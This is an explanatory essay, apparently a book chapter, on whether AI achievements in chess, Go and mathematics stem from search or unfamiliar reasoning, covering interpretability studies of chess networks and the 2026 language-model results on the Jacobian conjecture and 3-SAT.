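AlphaZero uses both a network and a search to choose moves. To separate their effects, researchers study networks that process a position once and choose a move with little or no search.

A 270-million-parameter network from Google DeepMind, playing without search, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) note that the same system was rated only 2299 in a tournament against other programs, and they prefer to call it a "master" rather than a "grandmaster". *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, when both use search. These ratings are on different scales, so subtracting them doesn't show exactly how much search adds, but it clearly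 adds a great deal.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, trained probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, on DeepMind's network. The probes were right up to 85% of the time in the early layers but only between 50% and 65% of the time by layer 15 of 18, and the researchers concluded that the later layers drift towards "alien representations". That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which shows that the six concepts fade but not what replaces them. A network may drop a fact about the centre once it has used it to compare moves, just as the final line of a calculation needn't contain the intermediate results.

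Experiments that interfere with a network are more informative. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela's network, with its search switched off, looks ahead to future moves or just matches patterns on the board. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

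Leela's network keeps a separate list of numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues changed a small detail of a position so that the right move no longer worked. They ran the network on both versions, then copied the numbers for a single square from the altered version into the original. If the network then gave the right move a lower probability, the original numbers for that square had held information important to choosing it.

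The square of the *third* move, h4 in the example, turned out to matter a great deal, although the network was only choosing the first. In one layer, replacing its numbers reduced confidence by an average amount that would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For the most important of the remaining squares in each puzzle, the same calculation gives a fall from 50% to about 37%. (These figures leave out the square of the first move and the square that the researchers had altered.)

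Jenner and colleagues also found a component that passes information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. It assigns each pair of squares a number that controls how much information flows between them. Setting one of these numbers to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, would cut a 50% probability to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found signs that the network considers several lines and looks up to seven moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, though this depends heavily on the position.

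A claim of alien cognition would need causal evidence like this, and here the evidence points to something people do all the time, which is to think through a sequence of moves before playing the first. The puzzles were selected to make such look-ahead likely, so the result doesn't show that the network looks ahead in every position.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that the network sometimes has the right move in a middle layer but plays a different one. They converted each layer's numbers into a choice of move, as if the network had stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the solution and the final layer did not. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate. Look-ahead still worked normally in these positions, but 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead.

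Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers had learned to prefer safe play, which is sensible in most positions. When they adjusted the network's internal numbers to weaken this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. The network seems to have found the brilliant moves but rejected them for safer ones, which looks more like ordinary caution than alien thinking. This also suggests that some of the startling sacrifices by programs of this kind depend on search, which can check that a sacrifice works and choose it even when the network favors a safer move. Search also chose move 37, which the policy network had rated unlikely.

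The behaviour of these networks also changes with the objective. Miłosz and colleagues started with a strong network, of the type described in *Chessformer* (2026), that had learned to imitate Leela's search. They trained it further by having it play itself without search. About 2,000 steps raised its accuracy on mate-in-four puzzles from 77% to 81%, and it played at least as well as before. When they trained the same network only on puzzles, it improved most at tactics but lost about 260 rating points in games. The second result shows that a network can get better at finding spectacular moves while its overall play gets worse, though neither experiment measured strangeness.

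### Blind spots in Go

A system's mistakes can reveal more than its good moves about how it represents a game. The rules of Go determine which moves are good, so very different players may agree on them, but players can go wrong in many different ways.

Lee won the fourth game of the 2016 match after AlphaGo responded badly to his move 78. DeepMind later said it had fixed the weakness. Researchers have since found a more striking one in other Go programs that play well above the human level. An opponent lets the program surround a group of stones, then surrounds the program's surrounding ring. The program keeps treating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Amateurs have beaten these programs with this trick, although a reasonably good human player would notice the danger in time.

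This is good evidence that the networks don't judge the safety of a group as people do. A person who understands why surrounded stones die can apply that understanding to a ring, but the networks evidently learned something that works for ordinary shapes and fails for this one. It is weaker evidence that the networks use a concept foreign to people, because such rings seldom arise in self-play and the networks had little reason to learn about them. Lack of experience misleads people too, as it did the grandmasters who played against an endgame table.

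### How search becomes judgement

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, saw search as part of thinking, so the two need not be rival explanations for an unhuman result. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) proposed that intelligent systems, including people, solve problems by *heuristic search*: they generate possible solutions and modify them step by step, using what they know to decide where to look. On this view, a chess master and a chess program both search, but the master can search much less because of what they know. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search is not a measure of intelligence.

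If they are right, a machine that searched may still have been thinking. But their claim is a hypothesis, and it fits some kinds of thinking better than others. For example, a master who recognises a familiar position and immediately knows the right move hardly seems to be searching.

AlphaZero's training suggests where such instant judgement can come from, since it gradually turns the results of search into habits of the network. McGrath and colleagues describe the cycle, which AlphaTensor later used for its subtraction game:

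1. The system plays against itself. In each position, the network suggests moves and the tree search explores them.
2. The system records what share of the search's visits went to each move, and later who won the game.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to those shares and its prediction of the winner comes closer to the actual result.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

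Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search tries all three and finds that the third wins a piece a few moves later, so it divides its visits 20%, 10% and 70%. The network then learns to favour the third move in similar positions before any search. Next time, the search doesn't have to rediscover the move and can use its visits to explore what follows.

The version of AlphaZero that McGrath and colleagues studied trained for a million steps, each using 4,096 positions. That is about 4 billion positions in total, though some may have been repeats, and each position came with the results of its own search. The network can't store all this as an endgame table would, so it has to find regularities, such as piece values. The concepts that Schut and colleagues taught to grandmasters may be other regularities that AlphaZero found because its searches examined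 more positions than people do.

The network imitates the search imperfectly. Miłosz and colleagues report that when their starting network failed a puzzle, the winning move was its second choice 71% of the time. The search spreads its visits over several promising moves, and the network had learned to favor those moves without always ranking them correctly.

All this complicates the replication test, because removing AlphaZero's network also removes what it learned from billions of searched positions. A plain search that plays worse may be missing only the results of earlier searches. A fairer comparison would give the plain search as much computing power as AlphaZero used in training and play combined, and some way to keep what it found. But a program that kept its results in a compact form and applied them to new positions would itself have a learned model.

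## The 2026 Jacobian counterexample and 3-SAT algorithm

In 2026, large language models settled two questions that had been open for decades. One model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials. Two others found faster algorithms for 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. Nobody could have enumerated every candidate in either case, and neither goal was obscure, so wide search and unusual objectives explain these results less easily than they explain a sorting routine.

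### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, the map (x, y) → (x + y², y) sends (3, 2) to (7, 2). Another polynomial map, (u, v) → (u − v², v), undoes it and sends (7, 2) back to (3, 2).

The *Jacobian determinant* measures how much a map stretches the space around each point. For this example it is 1 everywhere. For (x, y) → (x², y) it is 2x, which is zero when x = 0. That map can't be undone because it sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0). Where the determinant isn't zero, points very close together go to different places. The Jacobian conjecture was that a polynomial map with the same non-zero determinant everywhere also sends distant points to different places and has a polynomial inverse.

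The conjecture was problem 16 on the mathematician Steve Smale's list for the twenty-first century. Aragon, in *One Tiny Map*, counts 87 years of partial results and failed proofs. Then in July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a casual post on X, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The map has three inputs and these three outputs:

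- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). One of them is (1, −3/2, 13/2), where xy = −3/2. The three outputs there are −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though it remains open in two.

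### Could brute force have found it?

The mathematician Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls the verification extremely quick but thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find the formula. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables can have 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel. Three outputs of degree seven have only 360 coefficients between them. (Tao gives 1,299 and 120, but the first figure is a slip and the second counts one output.)

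The counterexample has 16 terms when multiplied out. There are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 16 terms from 360, so a computer trying a billion choices a second would need more than 80 billion years to try them all, even with only one set of coefficients for each.

A search that assumed the right pattern would be far smaller. If x has weight −1, y has weight 1 and z has weight 2, and a term's weight is the sum of the weights of its factors, then every term has weight 2 in the first output, 1 in the second and −1 in the third. The counterexample uses every term of the right weight that contains z at most once and has degree at most 7, 6 and 4 in the three outputs respectively. Anyone who guessed this pattern would have at most 18 equations to solve for 16 coefficients, which computer algebra can often manage. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, also found that simple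 properties explain which terms appear. This restricted search would make a good replication test, although its pattern would now come from the known answer.

### Three ways to split a cubic

Mathematicians worked out a reason for the formula after it appeared. Tao explains it through factoring. Multiplying a linear polynomial L = as + bt by a quadratic polynomial Q = cs² + dst + et² gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them can serve as L while the other two make up Q, so three different pairs give the same cubic. But if the cubic changes slightly, its factors also change only slightly, so we can still tell which one was L. Multiplication is therefore invertible locally but not globally, which is what a counterexample needs.

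Two conditions reduce the five coefficients to three free inputs:

1. Require a²e − abd + b²c = 1. This quantity is zero when L and Q share a factor, so the condition keeps them apart. It also fixes their scale, since otherwise one could double L and halve Q without changing the product.
2. Require the coefficient of s²t in the product, ad + bc, to be 1. The other three coefficients of the cubic become the outputs, apart from factors of 2.

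The three points that collide in the counterexample correspond to the three ways of splitting the cubic s²t − t³/4.

| Input (x, y, z) | L | Q |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | s² − t²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | st + t²/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −s − t/2 | −st + t²/2 |

The remaining step is to describe every allowed pair using polynomials in three free variables, x, y and z. The two conditions determine d and e from a, b and c, but the formulas divide by a. When a = 0, the conditions become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, which force b and c to be 1. This suggests setting a = x and b = 1 + xy. With c = 1 − 3xy/2 − x²z/2, all the divisions come out exactly, so d and e are polynomials too. Tao calls this a miracle and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. The exact division happens only for certain choices of the second condition.

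All the ingredients are standard algebra, but we can't infer that Fable used them. It might have started from factoring, or guessed a pattern of terms and solved for the coefficients. Tao doesn't say in his post how Fable found the formula, what Alpöge asked it or how many attempts it made. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work that led to the map, so people at least chose the problem.

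They may also have chosen a neglected side of the conjecture. If most mathematicians had been trying to prove it, few would have been looking for counterexamples, just as Kauers and Moosbauer hadn't tried to beat 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) asked Claude which side most mathematicians had been on, and Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample.

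### 3-SAT and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, called clauses, that must all hold. Each clause joins at most three variables, or their negations, with "or":

(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C) and (A or not B or not C)

Making A true and B false satisfies all three, whatever C is. With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings to try. The page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* gives the best running time known in August 2026 as about 1.307ⁿ. For 100 variables, that is roughly 400 billion steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for trying every setting.

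In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which says that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. The 1.307ⁿ method takes about 2^(0.39n) steps. The hypothesis allowed better algorithms to lower the 0.39, but not to make it shrink towards zero as formulas grow.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that do make it shrink. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent in the algorithm's running time is at most a constant times n × log log n ÷ √(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. The algorithm also counts the solutions instead of just checking whether one exists. Fortnow notes that the method gives nothing new for some other hard problems, such as finding the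 shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

### How Anthropic's algorithm counts solutions

Matrix multiplication can count the solutions of a formula with three two-variable clauses, each sharing one variable with each of the others. For example, (A or B) and (B or C) and (C or A) is true exactly when at most one variable is false, so it has four solutions. We can write each clause as a 2×2 matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), where the 0 marks the case in which both its variables are false. Multiplying the three matrices gives a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), whose diagonal entries add up to 1 + 3 = 4, the number of solutions.

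Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains how the algorithm extends this to many nodes:

1. Turn the formula into a network in which every node has a link to every other. Each link carries a string of bits, and each node has a table with an entry for every combination of strings on its links. Multiplying one entry from each table, and adding up the products over all possible strings, gives the number of solutions.
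2. Give the two ends of each link separate copies of its string, and add a test that the copies are equal.
3. Rewrite the tests on several links together as a sum of terms, some added and some subtracted.
4. For each term, merge groups of nodes in the order that is cheapest for that term.
5. Repeat the process on the smaller network.

A single bit shows why step 3 helps. If the two copies p and q are each 1 or −1, then (1 + pq)/2 equals 1 when they agree and 0 when they don't. Each of its two terms splits into a factor for p and a factor for q, so the link no longer ties the nodes together. But this saves nothing, because it replaces two possible values with two terms.

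The saving comes from rewriting several tests at once. One tool is the eight-square identity, known since the nineteenth century, which turns the product of two sums of eight squares into a single sum of eight squares. The version for two squares is shorter:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Multiplying out the left side gives four squares, while the right side has two. When each sum has eight squares, 64 squares are reduced to eight. Majdoddin calculates that for four nodes, with N possible strings on each link, one round of the method takes about N^3.93 steps using the fastest known matrix multiplication. Two older families of methods need at least N⁴ steps.

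Repeating the process increases this small gain. Each additional level squares the number of nodes the method can handle and, in the version Majdoddin uses, divides the exponent per bit by √2. The table starts from four nodes for illustration.

| Extra levels | Nodes | Exponent per bit, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 65,536 | 0.35 |
| 4 | about 4.3 billion | 0.25 |

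Every two levels halve the exponent and quadruple the logarithm of the number of nodes, which is why the running time contains the square root of a logarithm. The hypothesis is false because the exponent keeps falling, though extremely slowly.

### OpenAI's dial

OpenAI's paper contains two algorithms. The one with the better bound also merges tables in a network. The other works differently. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains it with the clauses (A or B) and (B or C), which together have five solutions. Because the clauses share B, we can't count the solutions for each one separately and multiply the results.

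The algorithm gradually replaces B in the second clause with a mixture, (1 − T) × B + T × C. At T = 0 the formula is unchanged. At T = 1 the second clause becomes "C or C", so the formula splits into two unconnected parts with 3 solutions and 1 solution, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3. Between these settings the total follows the line 5 − 2T. The algorithm computes the line's value (3) and slope (−2) at T = 1, then follows the line back to T = 0, where the total is 5.

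In a large formula the line becomes a curve, so the algorithm needs values and rates of change at several settings of T. It also can't cut every link at once, so it still passes short summaries between parts of the formula, such as how many variables in a group are true. The difficulty was keeping the total computation well below 2ⁿ steps.

Neither company's algorithm has any practical use. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin estimates that the proved bound for Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier methods only above about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, even after his improvements. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, shows that the algorithm in the main part of OpenAI's paper tries every setting of the variables when there are fewer than 2^(10 billion) of them, which covers any formula that fits in a computer. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards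 Optiland* (2026) that no version of the method will ever beat the solvers people use in practice.

A working programmer would never write such algorithms, because the objective rewards slow growth in running time as formulas become infinitely large and doesn't measure speed on real ones. But theorists had used that objective for decades, so it can't explain why they missed the result. Part of the reason may be that they expected the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) to be true. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) write in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds if not thousands of results assumed it. Many researchers were relying on the hypothesis, and probably far fewer were trying to refute it.

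### What people contributed

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", writing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and a Lean version of the proof exists. The website hosting the paper labels it as mainly AI-generated text, with human understanding of "some parts".

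OpenAI's paper is dated 17 October, a day after Anthropic's model found its algorithm. An internal OpenAI model produced the result, but Fortnow doesn't say in his account how much people helped. OpenAI asked Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study the proof. They write in *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* that OpenAI told them it already had the refutation, so they evidently became involved after the discovery.

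OpenAI announced its result on 26 October, and by 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof with a somewhat slower algorithm, as Computational Complexity reported. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described a self-contained, 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. Mazor and Pass say the main ideas were their own, but they used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and possible proofs.

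### Repeated sampling as a search

A language model's output is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. Asking it many times and keeping any answer that passes a check is a form of guided search. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and five thousand have a more than 99% chance. The method suits problems with a quick and reliable check. A computer can test a proposed Jacobian counterexample almost instantly, and Lean can check a proof written in its language.

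The number of attempts therefore affects how we should interpret a success. If Fable found its formula in one attempt out of ten, its search was well directed, but if it needed a million, the success came largely from checking the results. Neither Tao's account of the counterexample nor the one by Ramos and colleagues gives this number. For 3-SAT, Anthropic's statement gives the 14 million tokens but not how many separate attempts they cover or whether they include earlier failures.

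Even so, the token count limits how wide the successful search could have been. At about 700 tokens a page, 14 million tokens make 20,000 pages, or five and a half years of work for a person writing ten pages a day. If trying an idea takes at least a page, the model tried at most 20,000 ideas, while DeepMind's random search for sorting routines tried up to 31 trillion programs. The Claude model must have been far more selective, unless a great many failed runs went uncounted.

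Laboratories also search across problems. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, and that its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. If both figures count problems the same way, the AI was given more than 3,700. A company that tries thousands of famous problems can expect to solve the ones that suit its model, even if nobody can predict which those are. This may help explain why these particular problems were solved, but not how a model solved any one of them.

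### New combinations of known ideas

Known ideas account for much of both 3-SAT algorithms. Anthropic lists 92 references, including work on networks of tables, how fast matrices can be multiplied, and the octonions, an eight-part number system closely related to the eight-square identity. Dias and Lima trace OpenAI's dial method to the reconstruction of curves from values and slopes, error-correcting codes, and an established way of splitting a formula into sparser ones. The lists don't prove which sources the models drew on, because people and models can add references while writing up a result.

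A specialist in 3-SAT might know nothing about octonions, while a language model has been trained on texts about both. This breadth of training, rather than the number of candidates tried, could produce a surprising result from a fairly short search. It would also explain why O'Donnell and Kintali could rework the argument within two days, and why two companies' models, presumably trained on much of the same literature, reached the same result at about the same time.

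However, recombining known mathematics doesn't distinguish machines from people. Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch once suggested that an earlier AI result was a special case because the mathematics it needed was already known. He withdrew the suggestion in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026) because he suspects that 99% of theorems use known mathematics.

### Was any of the reasoning unfamiliar?

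Experts reacted most strongly to the results, not to the reasoning behind them. Brunner and colleagues describe the "initial shock" of learning that the hypothesis was false. Tao used "massive miracle" to describe how the Jacobian formula looks without its explanation.

Readers complained that OpenAI's October papers were badly written. Fortnow replied in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that people write messy proofs too. As a student, he spent many hours checking every step of a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he couldn't give any.

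Unfamiliar reasoning is harder to rule out for the Jacobian counterexample than for the 3-SAT algorithms, because the published explanation came after the formula and one step of it still looks like luck. But this gap in the evidence doesn't show that alien cognition was involved. Fable's working notes might show whether it started from factoring, solved equations for a guessed pattern, or did something else. Even the notes might omit part of what happened inside the network, and neither Tao's account nor Anthropic's statement about the 3-SAT result describes any attempt to examine the network itself.

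The 3-SAT algorithms are best explained as a new combination of known ideas, found with an unknown amount of repeated sampling. We can't yet tell whether the counterexample came from a wide search or a well-aimed guess.
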